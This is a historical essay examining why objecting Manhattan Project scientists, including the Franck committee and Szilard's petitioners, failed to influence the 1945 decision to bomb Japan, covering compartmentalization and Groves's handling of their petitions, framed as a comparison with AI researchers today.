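# Why atomic scientists had little leverage over the use of the bomb in 1945, and what it implies for AI researchers

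## Who decided on the use of the bomb, and what did the objecting scientists want?

The United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 and on Nagasaki three days later, killing more than 100,000 people, most of them civilians. The bombs were built by the Manhattan Project, a secret US Army programme with British and Canadian participation. At its peak the project employed about one in every thousand Americans, according to *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022). Many of its scientists had joined because they feared that Germany would build such a weapon first. After Germany surrendered in May 1945, some of them asked the government to hold the bomb back or to set conditions on its use against Japan. The government went ahead, as other scientists on the project, including several of the most senior, thought it should.

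Some AI researchers are in a comparable position today, since they build systems that companies and governments then decide how to use. Ord wrote his study with such technologies in mind, but he warns against using the history of the bomb to predict what will happen with them. He expected the developers to be several companies rather than rival governments, with no world war to drive them. How far the comparison holds depends on why the objectors of 1945 failed, which in turn depends on who was deciding and what the objectors wanted.

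### The chain of command

President Harry Truman had final authority over the use of the bomb. He took office on 12 April 1945, when Franklin Roosevelt died, and received his first full briefing on the bomb thirteen days later from Secretary of War Henry Stimson and General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project. Groves brought a 23-page memorandum to the meeting, which lasted 45 minutes at most. In *The Most Awful Responsibility*, the historian Alex Wellerstein finds it hard to imagine anyone digesting so much new material in that time.

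Historians disagree about what Truman then decided. Groves said in an interview from about 1963 that there was no formal paper in which the president ordered a bomb dropped on a given place after a given date. *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II* (Burr, 2005), a guide to the declassified documents, describes the competing interpretations. Gar Alperovitz and Martin Sherwin argue that Truman made a real choice between forms of diplomacy and warfare. Barton Bernstein finds that Truman never questioned the assumption that the United States would use the bomb, and Robert Norris says Truman decided not to override existing plans.

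The dispute affects how much chance the scientists had of stopping the bomb's use. If Truman was weighing options, a good argument that reached the right people might have persuaded him, but if he was letting an existing plan go ahead, the objectors needed him to step in and stop it, which is a lot to ask of a president a few months into the job. A note from the day after Nagasaki supports the second view. Groves had reported that another bomb would soon be ready, and General George Marshall, the Army Chief of Staff, wrote at the bottom of the memorandum that the army must not release it over Japan without the president's express authority. The instruction makes most sense if the army had until then been acting under a standing approval. That same afternoon, according to one cabinet member's diary, Truman said he had given orders to stop the atomic bombing.

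A handful of men stood between Truman and the laboratories. Stimson, the civilian head of the War Department, had enough authority to strike Kyoto, the old imperial capital, from the list of targets although Groves wanted it there. James Byrnes, whom Truman had picked as his next secretary of state, represented the president in discussions of atomic policy and pressed for early use. Marshall, the country's senior soldier, worried in late May about the "opprobrium" that might follow an ill-considered use of the weapon. Groves ran the project from day to day, and most of the scientists' messages to Washington had to pass through him.

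The scientists worked at widely separated sites, of which three matter most here. Those at Los Alamos in New Mexico, led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, designed and assembled the bombs. Plants at Oak Ridge in Tennessee separated out uranium-235, the rare form of uranium used in the Hiroshima bomb. The Metallurgical Laboratory, or Met Lab, at the University of Chicago had worked out how to make plutonium, which was used in the Nagasaki bomb. Most of the organised objection came from Chicago. The physicist Nina Byers (2002), in *Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb*, notes that the Met Lab had largely solved its main problems by then and that its staff had begun to discuss the world after the war. The scientists at Los Alamos were still racing to finish, and few of them asked whether they should go on.

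### What the three committees were for

Three advisory bodies dealt with the bomb that spring, and they had quite different jobs.

The Target Committee worked out where and how to drop the bomb, but was not asked whether to use it. Groves set up the committee in late April with officers and scientists, including the mathematician John von Neumann. Its May meetings, one of them in Oppenheimer's office, covered topics from the height of detonation to the psychological effect on Japan. Derry and Ramsey (1945), in *Target Committee Recommendations*, record that the physicist Dr Stearns had surveyed possible targets in large urban areas more than three miles across. The members also wanted cities that a blast would damage effectively and that the air force was unlikely to bomb before August.

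The Interim Committee advised on policy. Stimson formed it in May with Truman's approval and chaired it. The other members were his assistant George Harrison, Byrnes, Under Secretary of the Navy Ralph Bard, Assistant Secretary of State William Clayton, and three scientific administrators, Vannevar Bush, James Conant and Karl Compton. Accounts differ on whether the committee's task included advising on the bomb's use. The US Department of Energy's *Debate over How to Use the Bomb* includes the proper wartime use of atomic weapons in its charge. The official wording in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Interim Committee* (2014) covers wartime controls, publicity, post-war research and legislation, and does not mention use. The committee still recommended on 1 June that the bomb be used against Japan as soon as possible, without warning, and aimed at a war plant surrounded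 by workers' houses.

Groves later claimed that the committee existed mainly to show Americans and foreign leaders that civilians had shared in the decision, rather than to give advice. His recollections tend to flatter him, and Wellerstein urges heavy scepticism towards them. But the committee's official charge omits the question of using the bomb, which gives this claim some support.

Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Arthur Compton, who directed the Met Lab and was Karl Compton's brother, made up the Scientific Panel that advised the Interim Committee. The Department of Energy describes the Panel as the intended link between the scientists and the policymakers. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History says officials also wanted to calm discontent in the laboratories, and cites the Franck Report and Leo Szilard's petition as examples of that discontent. But both documents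 came after the Panel sat with the committee on 31 May, so if officials did have this motive, they were reacting to earlier discontent.

### What the objectors asked for

The first of the two documents came from a committee of seven at the Met Lab under James Franck, a Nobel Prize-winning physicist who had left Germany. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945), dated 11 June, advised against an early, unannounced attack on Japan. It proposed that the United States first demonstrate the bomb to representatives of the United Nations (then the wartime allies) in a desert or on a barren island. After that, the country might still use it against Japan if the United Nations and the American public approved, perhaps after an ultimatum.

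The Franck Report's argument was about the arms race that would follow the war, and it depended on whether nations could agree to control atomic weapons. If they could, a surprise attack would wreck the trust that any agreement needed, since few would believe a country that had secretly built such a weapon, suddenly used it, and now wanted it abolished. If they could not, even a harmless demonstration would be a mistake, because it would start the race at once. Franck and his colleagues thought other nations might need three or four years to overcome the American head start and eight or ten to draw level, so it was better to keep them uncertain. The demonstration for which the report is remembered was therefore recommended on the condition that an agreement was possible. The report also allowed that, even without that prospect, postponement might be unwise if the public would not pay for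 further atomic work without seeing a result.

They also answered two objections in advance. The first was that scientists had started the project and could hardly object to the bomb it produced. They replied that their compelling reason for starting it had been fear of a German bomb. The second was that taxpayers would expect a return on their money, and they replied that the country had not used its large stocks of poison gas either.

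To an official, the weak point of the proposal from Franck and colleagues was that it offered little help in ending the war. Stimson was looking for a way to do that in 1945, and they were offering him a better chance of controlling atomic weapons in the 1950s. They doubted that the first bombs would break Japan's will to resist, given how much of its major cities ordinary bombing had already burned. That doubt applies at least as strongly to a demonstration, since an explosion on an empty island was unlikely to bring surrender if the loss of another city would not.

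The scientists did not form a single camp. The report lists a J. C. Stearns among its seven authors. He was very probably the scientist Joyce C. Stearns who, according to Government Executive's *The Federal Employees Who Singled Out Hiroshima for Atomic Destruction* (2015), had presented the shortlist of cities to the Target Committee a month earlier.

The petition came from Leo Szilard, the Hungarian-born physicist who had conceived the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and helped persuade Roosevelt to take up atomic research. In *A Petition to the President of the United States*, Szilard (1945) asked Truman to rule that the United States would not use atomic bombs in the war unless it had published in detail the terms it would impose on Japan, and Japan, knowing them, had refused to surrender. If Japan did refuse, Szilard wanted Truman himself to decide whether to use the bomb in light of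 the moral responsibilities involved.

The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016) describes Szilard's original text as a plea to avoid using the bomb at all costs, which he softened over several drafts. Seventy people signed the milder version of 17 July, from the eminent physicist Eugene Wigner to research assistants and a woman whose job title was "computer", meaning she did calculations.

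The petition and the Franck Report made different cases. In a covering letter of 4 July to the physicist Edward Teller, *Petition Request from Szilard to Edward Teller*, Szilard (1945) said that he had based the petition on moral considerations and deliberately left out expediency. The petition did not propose a demonstration of the bomb. Szilard said in 1960 that he had never thought a demonstration was the real issue, because he considered forcing surrender by threatening violence in a sense as immoral as using it, and he believed that negotiation could have ended the war. The petition's signers also conceded that atomic attacks might well be effective, which the Franck group had doubted. Of the seven members of that group, only Szilard and J. J. Nickson signed the July version.

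Neither document, then, was a plain demand never to use the bomb. Both left the government a route to using it.

### Leverage, and why being heard is something else

Leverage is the ability to get those in charge to decide differently than they would have without you. Stimson had leverage over the target list. Groves said afterwards that Kyoto would have been the first city bombed, but Stimson prevented it.

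The Potsdam Declaration went some way towards meeting the first request in Szilard's petition, but that does not show that the signers had leverage. The Allies published its surrender terms on 26 July, nine days after the date on the petition, and Japan did not accept them. The signers could fairly have called the declaration incomplete, since it mentioned neither the atomic bomb nor the future of the emperor. They had no part in the text, which officials had been drafting since June, and Truman, as Burr notes, never saw the petition.

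For people in the scientists' position, leverage has four ingredients:

1. Knowing enough to object. A technician who does not know that the metal in the furnace is for a bomb cannot protest against the bomb.
2. Reaching those who decide. An objection that stays in a general's safe has no more effect than one that nobody wrote.
3. Objecting while the matter is open. Officials who have already committed themselves need a much stronger reason to turn back.
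4. Having something to withhold. This may be labour, rare skill or a public endorsement, so long as the officials would miss it.

A person with knowledge, access and time may persuade a receptive official by argument alone. Having something to withhold starts to matter when the argument has failed.

The Scientific Panel had influence but expressed little dissent. Its members met the Interim Committee face to face, and Lawrence even raised the idea of a demonstration on 31 May, which the committee rejected. When the committee asked for the Panel's views on first use, the Panel replied in *Science Panel's Report to the Interim Committee* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945) that their colleagues disagreed with one another. The Panel sided with those who favoured immediate military use and saw "no acceptable alternative". The committee had recommended the same course two weeks before, so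 only a refusal could have tested how much leverage the Panel had.

Bard did refuse, at least in part. On 27 June he wrote a memorandum proposing that the United States give Japan a preliminary warning. Although he was a member of the Interim Committee and knew about the bomb, the policy did not change. It is uncertain whether he ever made the case to Truman. Alperovitz cites evidence that he did, while Bernstein points out that Bard later denied it and that the White House appointment logs support his denial.

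If the scientists influenced the officials on anything, it was on what to tell the Soviet Union. On 6 June Stimson informed Truman that the committee wanted to keep the bomb secret until the first one had fallen on Japan. Ten days later Compton and his colleagues on the Panel recommended telling Britain, Russia, France and China beforehand. On 21 June the committee advised Truman to mention the new weapon at the coming Allied conference at Potsdam, where he hinted at it to Stalin. According to Burr, many scientists wanted the Soviet Union to be told, whether or not they agreed with Franck. They had at least one powerful ally in Marshall, who had suggested inviting two Soviet scientists to watch the first test. The order of events suggests, but does not prove, that the Panel's advice helped.

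## How did compartmentalization weaken the scientists?

Most of the people who worked on the atomic bomb could not have objected to its use, because they did not know they were building one. General Groves compartmentalized the Manhattan Project, telling workers only what their own tasks required. The scientists who objected in 1945 did know about the bomb, so if compartmentalization weakened them, it must have done so in some other way.

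### The rule and the reasons for it

Groves told Freed (1963), who was interviewing him for a film, that nobody was to know more than his job required, but that he had to know everything it did require. Isegoria's *We made certain that each member of the project thoroughly understood his part* (2025), a blog post of extracts from Groves's memoir, puts the rule more bluntly, saying that each member understood his own part in the effort, "that, and nothing more".

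Groves wanted to keep the work secret from Germany, Japan and, almost from the start, the Soviet Union, which he regarded as a future enemy. He told Freed that the major purpose of the secrecy, which most people missed, was to achieve complete surprise when the bomb was used.

The rule was also a way of managing people. Groves thought that scientists worked better when they kept to their own problems, and the Nuclear Museum sums up the instruction to almost everyone below the top scientists at Los Alamos as "Stick to your knitting!" The historian Stanley Goldberg (1995) argues in *Groves and the Scientists* that Groves saw the scientists' work as crucial but as only one of many critical components. A profile of Goldberg's research, *Who Was the Man Behind the Manhattan Project?* (Isenstein, 1995), describes Groves dividing an enormous job into manageable pieces and putting them back together.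 On this view, the scientists were one department among several, and only the general's office needed to see the whole. This is an efficient way to build something, but it leaves each department badly placed to argue about what the product is for.

Compartmentalization predated Groves. According to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, the civilian committee that took over uranium research in June 1940 already required it strictly, two years before the army arrived. In 1939, refugee physicists had tried to organise voluntary censorship of fission papers. Ord relates that the most prominent advocate of secrecy was Leo Szilard, who persuaded Enrico Fermi not to publish his work on graphite, a material needed for one type of reactor. Szilard, who wrote the 1945 petition, had therefore helped to start the secrecy that later hindered him, although an agreement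 among physicists not to publish is much milder than an army rule about whom they may talk to.

Officials probably didn't design compartmentalization to silence dissent, since it was in force years before anyone objected to bombing Japan. But some officials saw early on that secrecy gave them power over scientists. Wellerstein's *Documents from Restricted Data* reproduces a February 1942 letter from Vannevar Bush, who then oversaw the uranium work. Bush wrote that if practical results came to look imminent, the government would do well to take in "practically every physicist in the country" with relevant knowledge and put them under thorough control. He worried that scientists would talk, and he suggested bringing in even those who might be security risks, since a secrecy oath and observation would limit what they could spread.

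### How well the secrecy worked

The secrecy seems to have held against Germany and Japan. Ord finds little sign that either country's spies achieved much. Groves also achieved the surprise he wanted, and he credited it for how quickly Japan surrendered, though he was not a neutral judge.

The project's secrecy failed badly against the Soviet Union. The physicists Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, neither of whom knew about the other, both passed details of the bomb's design from Los Alamos. One Soviet estimate put the material gained from atomic espionage at 10,000 typewritten pages, and Ord reports that historians often credit the espionage with saving the Soviet programme one to two years. American officials were unaware of it. Aftergood (2014), in *“Ingenuity” Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage*, quotes the project's internal history, written in 1944, which claimed that prompt action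 had kept any substantial information from reaching foreign spies. Security staff carried out more than 1,500 leak investigations, according to FAS's *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014). Most of the leaks they traced came from carelessness or ignorance, according to the National Counterintelligence Center.

Tighter compartments would probably have given Fuchs and Hall less to pass on, since they worked at the one site where Groves had relaxed the rule for scientists. But David Greenglass, a machinist who worked on the explosive lenses for the plutonium bomb, gave the Soviets details of those same lenses. A need-to-know rule cannot stop someone from betraying what he needs to know. Ord concludes that AI developers with security as good as that of Los Alamos would still lose key ideas to rivals within about two months to two years.

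Compartmentalization constrained honest objectors more than spies, who had already decided to break its rules. A scientist who hoped to persuade the government had to obey them, because a breach would have ruined his standing with the officials he wanted to convince.

### What the objectors did not know

The rule most obviously affected the labourers and plant operators. Groves put peak employment at close to 150,000, and Oak Ridge National Laboratory reports that most participants were labourers who had no idea what their work was for. Groves told Freed that he had used the secrecy to appeal to their pride, since a person could feel important by saying that his work was too secret to discuss.

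Compartmentalization left the scientists who understood what the plants were for with no means of appealing to the people who ran them. The project depended on the labour of construction and plant workers at least as much as on physics. Ord calculates that all the scientific work came to only 8 per cent of the cost, while separating uranium took about 60 per cent. The effect on the objectors is easy to overrate, though, because few construction workers were likely to stop work over the fate of Japanese cities in the fourth year of a war, even if they had known what they were building.

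The Met Lab scientists knew about the bomb, but compartmentalization kept them from knowing the state of the war or the plans for ending it. Very few people in Washington knew about all of these. When Groves asked General Marshall early in 1945 to assign two staff officers to plan the bombing operation, Marshall asked whether there was any reason Groves could not do it himself. Groves thought Marshall did not want to involve anyone else. By Groves's account, Roosevelt would not even tell the State Department about the project.

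Three gaps in the Chicago scientists' knowledge mattered most.

- **The targets.** The shortlist of cities was outside their work, with one probable exception. If the J. C. Stearns of the Franck committee was the man who had presented that shortlist in May, one of the seven authors knew it well. The rule forbade him to tell the other six, and nothing in their report suggests that he did.
- **The invasion.** American forces were preparing to land on the southern island of Kyushu. Groves told Freed that landings in Japan would have cost anywhere from 250,000 to a million men. Historians have disputed estimates of that size, but a chemist in Chicago could not dispute them in 1945, because he had no figures at all.
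- **The intercepts.** American codebreakers were reading cables between Tokyo and its ambassador in Moscow. In mid-July these showed Japan seeking Soviet mediation while rejecting unconditional surrender.

Szilard believed that negotiation could end the war, but he could not cite the intercepts. They might have helped his case, or hurt it by also showing how far apart the two sides were. His petition asked the government to publish its surrender terms, and nothing in it suggests that the signers knew officials had been drafting such terms since June. The signers pressed the government to do something it had already half decided to do, when they might have argued about what the terms should say.

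Officials could therefore dismiss the scientists' political advice as uninformed, and Groves did so in part when he told Freed that the objectors had overlooked the military value of surprise. This is unfair to the Franck Report, which weighed the American lives that sudden use might save against the loss of trust. A full briefing would not have answered Groves's other two complaints, which were that the objectors were bitterly anti-German but did not feel the same way about Japan, and that they seemed to care less than he did about American soldiers.

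There is better evidence that ignorance did not decide whether officials listened to the scientists. The four physicists on the Scientific Panel were nearly as badly informed. Oppenheimer testified in 1954 that they had known next to nothing about the military situation in Japan or whether an invasion was inevitable. The Interim Committee still asked for their opinion, and they gave the one it already held. Ralph Bard, the under secretary of the navy, knew a good deal about the war, but his dissent changed nothing. Lack of information made a dissenting scientist easier to ignore, but officials did not hold it against scientists who agreed with them.

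### Why no coalition formed across the sites

Compartmentalization made it very hard to organise an objection from every laboratory, which would have been harder to dismiss than one from Chicago alone. Nobody could travel between sites without Groves's permission, according to the Nuclear Museum. At Los Alamos, scientists needed both Oppenheimer's authority and clearance from the security office to visit another site, according to the Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security*. Censors read personal mail there from December 1943, and the security office monitored some long-distance calls.

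Szilard's petition had seventy signatures, equal to about 1 per cent of the project's scientists. Ord cites an estimate of 6,000 to 10,000 scientists in total, with a third to a half of them at Los Alamos. Scientists at Oak Ridge, whose research laboratory had grown out of the Met Lab, signed petitions of their own in July. So word did travel between those two sites, but the signatures were split among several petitions with different texts, each with few names.

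People who objected alone were easy to handle. Groves recalled a Quaker engineer who raised the question of killing. Groves said officials argued with him and explained the purpose of the work, without threatening him, and the engineer went back to it.

Secrecy also cut the scientists off from outsiders with power of their own. Wellerstein explains that the project's leaders feared Congress because it could cut off the money or force a public debate and so stop the work, which German intelligence probably could not do. In February 1945 Representative Albert Engel of Michigan, who had heard rumours of a substance that would keep Berlin burning for a year, threatened to attack the budget and air his concerns publicly unless Stimson told him the secret. Stimson refused, and Engel eventually gave way. He was angry about the spending, and he and the scientists who were worried about the bomb might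 have helped each other, but neither side could lawfully learn of the other's complaint.

Groves also feared open argument. He opposed a demonstration partly because it would have made the project public and started "a terrific argument in this country". He expected other scientists to join in and criticise the bomb's design. Supporters of a demonstration would have seen public argument as a benefit.

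### Why Chicago objected and Los Alamos mostly did not

Compartmentalization was probably not the main thing holding the scientists back. Los Alamos was the most open laboratory, but it produced less organised objection than Chicago.

Los Alamos owed its openness to a compromise. Groves first wanted to run it as a military laboratory with the scientists in uniform, but he backed down when many of the scientists Oppenheimer was trying to recruit objected. In June 1943, Oppenheimer set a policy that gave written material to anyone who could work better with it and left conversation unregulated. The laboratory also started a weekly colloquium on its technical problems. Groves complained that the staff were discussing too much of the overall project, and Oppenheimer answered that the meetings were good for morale. They agreed to admit the scientific staff but not technicians.

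The colloquium told scientists more about how the bomb worked, but not about how the government meant to use it. Groves still banned discussion of production schedules and of engineering details at the Met Lab and Oak Ridge, even though Los Alamos badly needed such information. If Oppenheimer was right about morale, the colloquium may also have tied scientists more closely to the project. Los Alamos was also far more closed to the outside world than a university in Chicago. The comparison is therefore evidence against the idea that secrecy within a laboratory kept scientists quiet, but we can learn little from it about the effect of secrecy between laboratories.

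The usual explanation for the difference is workload. Groves told Freed that the Chicago group was "not too much occupied" by 1945 and so had time for "academic discussions". He meant to belittle the objectors, but Nina Byers, who had no stake in doing so, draws the same contrast between Chicago and Los Alamos. Groves had kept the Chicago scientists on in case the plutonium plant at Hanford, Washington, ran into trouble, as it once did, and this gave them spare time to write their objections. His remark about anti-German feeling explains much less, since Los Alamos also had plenty of refugees from Europe.

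Oppenheimer's authority may also have weakened the scientists. He ran the laboratory, sat on the Scientific Panel, and would not let Szilard's petition circulate. Szilard had asked Edward Teller to sign it, and Teller sent Oppenheimer a copy of his refusal. Teller wrote that he did not feel it was his place to object to how the military used the weapon. He felt entitled to take up only one cause, lifting the secrecy around the broad issues of their work so that people would see that another war would be fatal. He thought using the bomb in combat "might even be the best thing" for that purpose. Secrecy had given him a reason to accept the bombing, because he could see no other way for the public to learn what the bomb was.

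Workload and Oppenheimer's authority both discouraged scientists at Los Alamos from political activity until August 1945, so it is hard to tell which mattered more. Later events suggest that workload did. Within weeks of the Japanese surrender, the scientists had formed an association to campaign for international control of atomic energy, even though Oppenheimer was still their director. But the bomb was public knowledge by then, and the easing of secrecy may also explain why they organized.

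## How did General Groves control what reached the president?

The Chicago scientists' written objections still had to reach someone who could act on them. Leo Szilard addressed his petition to Truman, and the Franck group wrote for Stimson, but there is no good evidence that either man read the document meant for him. Groves had a lot to do with this, since the army had run the Met Lab since 1943 and the lab's official papers went up through him. Some scientists and members of Stimson's staff also helped him.

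### How the petition ended up in a file

By 3 July, Szilard had a first version of his petition, which asked Truman not to use atomic bombs at all in the current phase of the war. According to *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President*, it had 59 signatures from Chicago, but Szilard held it back and rewrote it to win wider support. The rewriting took until 17 July. By then Truman had left Washington for the Potsdam conference, and he did not return until the day after the bombing of Hiroshima.

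The microbiologist Howard Gest traced the petition's path in *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb*. Gest was not neutral, because he had signed a petition himself while working as a chemist at Oak Ridge, but he worked from the War Department's file. Szilard's colleagues pressed him to use official channels, and on 19 July he reluctantly gave the petition to Arthur Compton, the director of the Met Lab. Compton passed it to Colonel Kenneth Nichols, the army engineer in charge at Oak Ridge, who sent it to Groves with a covering letter dated 25 July. Groves's office delivered it to Stimson's office on 1 August.

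The package's route looks like the ordinary chain of command, although Gest thinks Groves devised a circuitous one. The delay is more suspicious. Groves's office took about a week to send the papers on, although Compton and Nichols had between them taken nearly as long.

Groves could send documents quickly when he wanted to. *Use of atomic weapons in the war against Japan*, the Office of the Historian's State Department list of messages to Stimson at Potsdam, includes Groves's report of 18 July on the first bomb test. Stimson had the report in Germany by 21 July, when he took it to Winston Churchill. Churchill finished it the next day and told Stimson that he now understood why Truman had been so firm with the Russians, according to the diary entry reproduced by the Office of the Historian. The report therefore reached the president in three days, while the petition took thirteen to reach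 an office in Washington. The contrast shows that distance was not an obstacle, but it does not prove obstruction, because everyone at Potsdam was waiting for news of the test and not for the petition.

In his covering letter to Groves, Nichols recommended sending the papers on to the president "with the proper comments", because this would make it easier to control scientists who had political ideas and to confine them to proper channels. He also told Groves that the papers, taken together, generally supported the existing plans for the bomb.

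Nichols based that last claim on a poll of scientists at Chicago. Fifteen per cent wanted whatever military use would bring surrender soonest at least cost in American lives. Another 46 per cent wanted a military demonstration in Japan, followed by a new chance to surrender before full use of the weapon. Nichols later added the two figures and reported that 61 per cent favoured using the bomb against Japan in a military setting. In 1960, *U.S. News & World Report* instead added the 46 per cent to those who wanted a demonstration in the United States, and found that 72 per cent favoured some demonstration first. The phrase "military demonstration" was ambiguous enough to allow either reading, but Nichols's is harder to defend because the army did not plan to wait for a Japanese answer before full use, as that option required.

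The petition got no further than Stimson's office. Captain Gordon Arneson, who kept the Interim Committee's records, explained why in a May 1946 memorandum. He wrote that the proper authorities had already settled the question of use, that the scientists had had an adequate chance to express their views through the Scientific Panel, and that sending the papers to the White House would serve no useful purpose, particularly as the president was abroad. Stimson's assistant, George Harrison, put the papers in the secret file.

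The president's absence was a poor reason for not sending him the petition, since Stimson cabled him on 30 July about the public statement that would announce the bomb and had his approval the next day. The argument from the Scientific Panel was not much better, because the four men who officially represented the petitioners had already taken the opposite side. The real reason was Arneson's first, that the officials considered the matter closed and would not reopen it because of a petition.

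Arneson did not name the person who made the decision, and it is unclear whether Stimson took part. Gest writes in one passage that Stimson was still in Europe on 1 August and in another that he had returned on 30 July. The cable supports the 30 July return, so Stimson could have seen the petition, but nothing shows that he did.

Gest found no sign that anyone told Truman even the gist of the petition, during or after Potsdam. Szilard had tried to prevent this by putting one sheet, signed by twelve people, in an envelope addressed to the president and asking that only the person authorised to open the president's mail open it. Nichols listed the envelope as "supposedly" containing the petition, so it was probably still sealed on 25 July. Gest found it in the National Archives, roughly torn open and without any mark of receipt. The same file held about 152 signatures on three petitions from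 Chicago and Oak Ridge, about twice the number usually given for Szilard's.

### The Franck Report and Compton's covering note

The Franck Report moved faster. On 2 June, Compton briefed the Met Lab staff on the Interim Committee, and according to Atomic Archive's *The Franck Report and Its Critics*, the briefing set off the burst of work that produced the report. But Byers concludes that Compton seems not to have told them that the committee had agreed the day before to advise immediate use. He may not have known, although his brother sat on the committee. If Byers is right, Franck and his colleagues spent the next nine days writing to persuade the committee without knowing that it had already decided.

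By most accounts Franck himself took the report to Washington on 12 June and failed to see Stimson. In a covering note, Compton assured Stimson that the Scientific Panel would consider the report and give its views within a few days. He also complained that the report had neglected the lives that using the bomb would save and the warning that its use would give the world. Byers judges both complaints mistaken, and the first certainly was, since the Franck group had explicitly weighed American lives. She suspects that Compton meant to cancel the report's effect.

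That may be too harsh. Compton got the report to Stimson's office within a day of its date, which he didn't need to do if he wanted to bury it. But he also told Stimson, who was very busy, that he could wait for an opinion on it from a group that included Compton himself.

The Panel replied four days later and summarized its opponents' case in one sentence, which said that advocates of a purely technical demonstration wished to outlaw atomic weapons and feared that using them now would prejudice later negotiations. The summary was fair but left out nearly all of their reasoning. On 21 June the Interim Committee sided with the Panel. The committee had therefore heard the Franck Report's main argument, but only in brief and from people who had rejected it, which was still more of a hearing than the petition got.

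### Oppenheimer, Teller and the other laboratories

Groves's officers also limited how many people could sign. The physicist Eugene Wigner carried the petition from Chicago to Oak Ridge, where it gathered signatures quickly until the military authorities stopped it, arguing that the text breached security by implying that a usable bomb was close. According to one account, which Gest repeats, a colonel berated Wigner. The secrecy rules also gave information away. When the army suddenly banned telephone calls from Chicago and Oak Ridge to Los Alamos, Szilard concluded that the test must be near and that it was time to put the scientists' opposition on record.

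No signatures came from Los Alamos, and there is little evidence that Groves was responsible. Szilard's contact there, Edward Teller, decided not to circulate the petition. Some accounts say that Oppenheimer forbade it, but Gest found no such ruling and concludes that Oppenheimer talked Teller out of it. Teller said the same in a later interview quoted by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. He recalled Oppenheimer telling him that scientists had no business meddling in political pressure and knew too little about it, and said he was ashamed of having given in.

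His letter to Szilard at the time reads differently. In *Edward Teller's Reply to Szilard's Request*, Teller (1945) wrote that he had thought about Szilard's objections and decided to do nothing. He had no hope of clearing his conscience, because the work was so terrible that no protest would save the scientists' souls. If Szilard had convinced him, he would have stopped working rather than protest, but he was not convinced because he saw no chance of outlawing any single weapon. He offered to let Wigner and Franck see the letter and asked for their advice on whether it was a crime to go on working.

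Teller doesn't mention pressure from Oppenheimer in the letter. He may have written it partly with Oppenheimer, his director, in mind, since he sent him a copy. Still, the letter is probably better evidence than the interview, which Teller gave decades later, after he and Oppenheimer had become bitter opponents. The historian Martin Sherwin also sees evidence that the two men never disagreed about the petition. If so, Teller already agreed with what Oppenheimer was urging.

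Szilard could not easily dismiss Teller's view that combat use might be the best way to alert the public, because he had once held it himself. OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, a short biography from the US Energy Department's information office, describes a January 1944 letter in which Szilard urged Vannevar Bush to speed up work on the bomb. He reasoned that unless it was used in the present war, the public would never grasp its power or make the sacrifices peace required.

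### The case against Szilard

Groves wanted Szilard out of the way long before the petition. In October 1942, within weeks of taking over the project, he drafted a letter for Stimson to send to the Attorney General, asking the government to intern Szilard as an enemy alien for the rest of the war. *Leo Szilard* (Bernstein, 1987) describes the same plan as an attempt to imprison him as a security risk. Stimson refused, which shows that Groves could not always get his way with him.

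In *Szilard petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945*, Szilard (1945) told colleagues at the other sites that they would risk only the displeasure of some of the people in charge if they protested. He reminded them that many of them blamed ordinary Germans for not protesting against Nazi crimes, although those Germans would have risked their lives and liberty. On the same day Groves wrote to Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser and once Szilard's employer at Oxford, to ask what Szilard had discussed with him in Washington in May 1943. If Szilard had let slip any secrets, Groves could have charged him under the Espionage Act, as Gene Dannen (1995) explains in *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard, July 4, 1945*.

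Groves told Cherwell that he was gathering the facts to prevent any unjustified action. Cherwell's answer of 12 July gave him no evidence against Szilard. Cherwell recalled Szilard's security as "good to the point of brusqueness"; Szilard had declined to answer a question arising from their old work at Oxford because he now worked for the American government. Otherwise Szilard had mostly talked about preventing an arms race. Groves's letter is dated the same week that Szilard was sending out his petition, although the museum's account places this search for evidence after the bombings.

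None of this stopped Szilard, who probably knew nothing of the letter to Cherwell. The letter can hardly have caused the petition's failure, but it shows that Groves was handling a political objection as a security case, and he would not hurry to send the president papers from a man under investigation.

The more junior signers may have suffered more for signing. In a note to Szilard's petition, Dannen describes two undated army lists, probably from late 1945 and late 1946, that sorted the signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and often gave the date when each had left the project. He infers, plausibly but from the lists alone, that the army used them to retaliate. The museum reports that few signers continued working in the weapons programme, because many could not get clearance and others refused on moral grounds.

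Groves also kept the petition from the public. After the bombings Szilard moved to declassify it, but Groves had it classified as secret again. When Szilard demanded a reason in writing, an officer replied that he could not know what was in the general's mind, but assumed the concern was that readers might conclude there had been dissension in the project. The petition stayed secret until 1958. Stimson's 1947 article in *Harper's Magazine*, the best-known official defence of the bombing, did not mention it. Groves's control of the channel more clearly affected the public argument after the war than the decision itself.

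### Szilard's way round the channel

Szilard had tried to bypass Groves months earlier, and he nearly reached a president. He recalled in his *Reminiscences* that in the spring of 1945 he saw no point in approaching Groves, Bush or Conant, and that secrecy kept him from turning to any intermediate level of government. The president was the only person he was sure he was entitled to address. He wrote a memorandum that warned of an arms race with Russia, suggested delaying the bomb's use, and proposed international controls and a cabinet-level committee to hear the scientists.

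Szilard needed an introduction to get his memorandum read. He could not tell Albert Einstein what the trouble was, but Einstein wrote to Roosevelt on 25 March that Szilard was worried about the lack of contact between the scientists and the cabinet members who made policy. Szilard then approached Eleanor Roosevelt, who gave him an appointment for 8 May. He next showed the memorandum to Compton, expecting a scolding for going outside official channels, but Compton said he hoped the president would read it. Less than five minutes after Szilard returned to his office, Compton's assistant came in and told him that Roosevelt was dead.

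Szilard knew many people who could have reached Roosevelt but nobody who could reach Truman. He reasoned that the Manhattan Project was so large that it must employ someone from Kansas City, Truman's political base, and within three days he had an appointment at the White House. He took Walter Bartky, the Met Lab's associate director, with him. Truman's appointments secretary, Matthew Connelly, read the whole memorandum and agreed that it was serious. Connelly said that Truman had already guessed the subject and wanted them to see James Byrnes at his home in Spartanburg, South Carolina. The chemist Harold Urey joined them on the overnight train.

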